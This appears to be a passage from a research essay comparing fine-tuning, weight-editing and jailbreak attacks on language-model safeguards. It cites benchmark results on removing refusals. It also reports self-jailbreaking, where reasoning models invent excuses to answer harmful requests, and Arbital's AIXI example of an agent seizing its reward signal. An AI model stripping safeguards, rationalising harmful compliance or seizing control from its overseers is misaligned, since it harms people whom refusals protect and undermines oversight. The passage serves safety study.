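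A fine-tuning pass can process dozens of examples at once, so the difference in computation is smaller than these numbers suggest. Most of the experiments were also on 65 models that had unlearned biological knowledge, not on models trained to refuse. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. Tests on nine models trained to refuse gave similar results.

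Fine-tuning probably needs so little data because it doesn't have to teach the model anything new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that pretrained models already hold much of the harmful knowledge. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An attacker can suppress the refusal and leave the rest of the model largely intact.

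Developers of open models want refusals to survive such changes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, and tuned each attack over 40 trials. They kept only results where the model lost at most a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. On every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. Attacks on the weights were usually the most effective, while the embedding attack was comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

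One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% without the defence. Other defences helped more when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After tuning, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. Current methods may therefore offer some protection against a small amount of harmful data in a training set, but not against someone deliberately trying to remove the model's refusals.

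An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues edited a model's weights to weaken its internal signal for refusal. On a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, this raised the success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93%. They counted an attack as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. Choosing ten versions in advance gave the same result. Adding such edits to the defence's training reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

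### From jailbreaks to training and reasoning

Jailbreak experiments can seem to support a broader conclusion about AI safety. The argument has three premises:

1. Attackers that reason can break safeguards in far fewer attempts than a numerical search over text.
2. Ordinary training involves far more optimization than any jailbreak, but it has no adversary that is looking for a way past the safeguards.
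3. A capable model working out how to reach a goal resembles a reasoning attacker more than it resembles the training process.

If these claims are true, a reasoning adversary, whether a person or the model itself, may threaten safeguards more than training does, even though training involves much more optimization.

Quintin Pope argues for the second premise of this argument. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarizes his position that training a model is more like raising a child than like computer security, because training doesn't involve adversaries to the same extent. Users of the finished model may still be adversaries.

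Arbital's *AI safety mindset* comes closer to the third premise. It argues that an AI smarter than its designers would find unforeseen ways to satisfy its goal, and would cause many of the same failures as an intelligent adversary does in cryptography. But it attributes these failures to powerful optimization, whether or not anything hostile directs it, so it doesn't support a sharp contrast between adversaries and optimization. According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, holds the stricter view that nobody should build a powerful adversarial optimizer at all.

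### Four differences that could break the analogy

Gradients are weak when jailbreak search uses them to change a model's input text, but this weakness disappears when training uses them to change the model's weights. This is a serious problem for the argument. In experiments by Che and colleagues, GCG needed thousands of passes, while fine-tuning needed at most 16.

The best reply is that those fine-tuning attacks were deliberately aimed at the safeguard. Che and colleagues also trained models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The effects of this training varied across models in much the same way as the effects of gradient-free text attacks, while adversarial fine-tuning followed a different pattern. If that holds more generally, the purpose of the optimization matters as well as what it changes.

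Ordinary training can still weaken a safeguard as a side effect. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that several models gave steadily more harmful replies as they trained on mathematics problems. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found a much larger effect in models trained to reason about mathematics or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but the comparison leaves little doubt that training can severely damage safeguards without an adversary.

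A defender of the argument can reply that this damage is easy to repair because the training process, unlike an adaptive attacker, doesn't search for a way around the repair. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training data, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. This supports the narrower claim that a developer who controls the training and checks the results can repair accidental damage more easily than they can counter a determined attack. If the developer doesn't check, the released model may comply with harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

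A model reasoning at run time also has no gradient, so it lacks the information that makes attacks on weights so efficient. But people and attacker models usually have no gradient either, and they often do better than GCG. Yong and Bach found that reasoning alone can lead a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model's written reasoning contained an excuse that the user never gave, such as assuming that a request to commit a crime came from a security professional. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already identified the request as harmful. Strengthening the internal signal for harm after one of these excuses could restore refusals, which suggests that the excuses helped cause the answers.

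But in this example, reasoning and training combined to defeat a safeguard, so it doesn't separate their effects. The models made these excuses after training had already made them more compliant, and there is no sign that they were pursuing a goal of their own. Treating reasoning and training as rival threats leaves out the possibility that they can work together.

Finally, human attackers can choose their goals freely, while a model's goals come from its training. A person who wants a forbidden answer has a reason to keep looking for a way past a refusal, but a well-trained model may not, however capable it is. Arbital responds with the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its creators might expect to control it by rewarding good behaviour, but it would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. It would do this even without hostility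 towards them, because their control obstructs its goal.

AIXI is an idealized maximizer, and today's language models may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Arbital also accepts that an AI would not be an adversary if everything went right, though it calls this a large "if". Jailbreak experiments can't show how likely a model is to develop a goal that conflicts with its safeguards, because in nearly all of them the researchers chose the attacker's goal.
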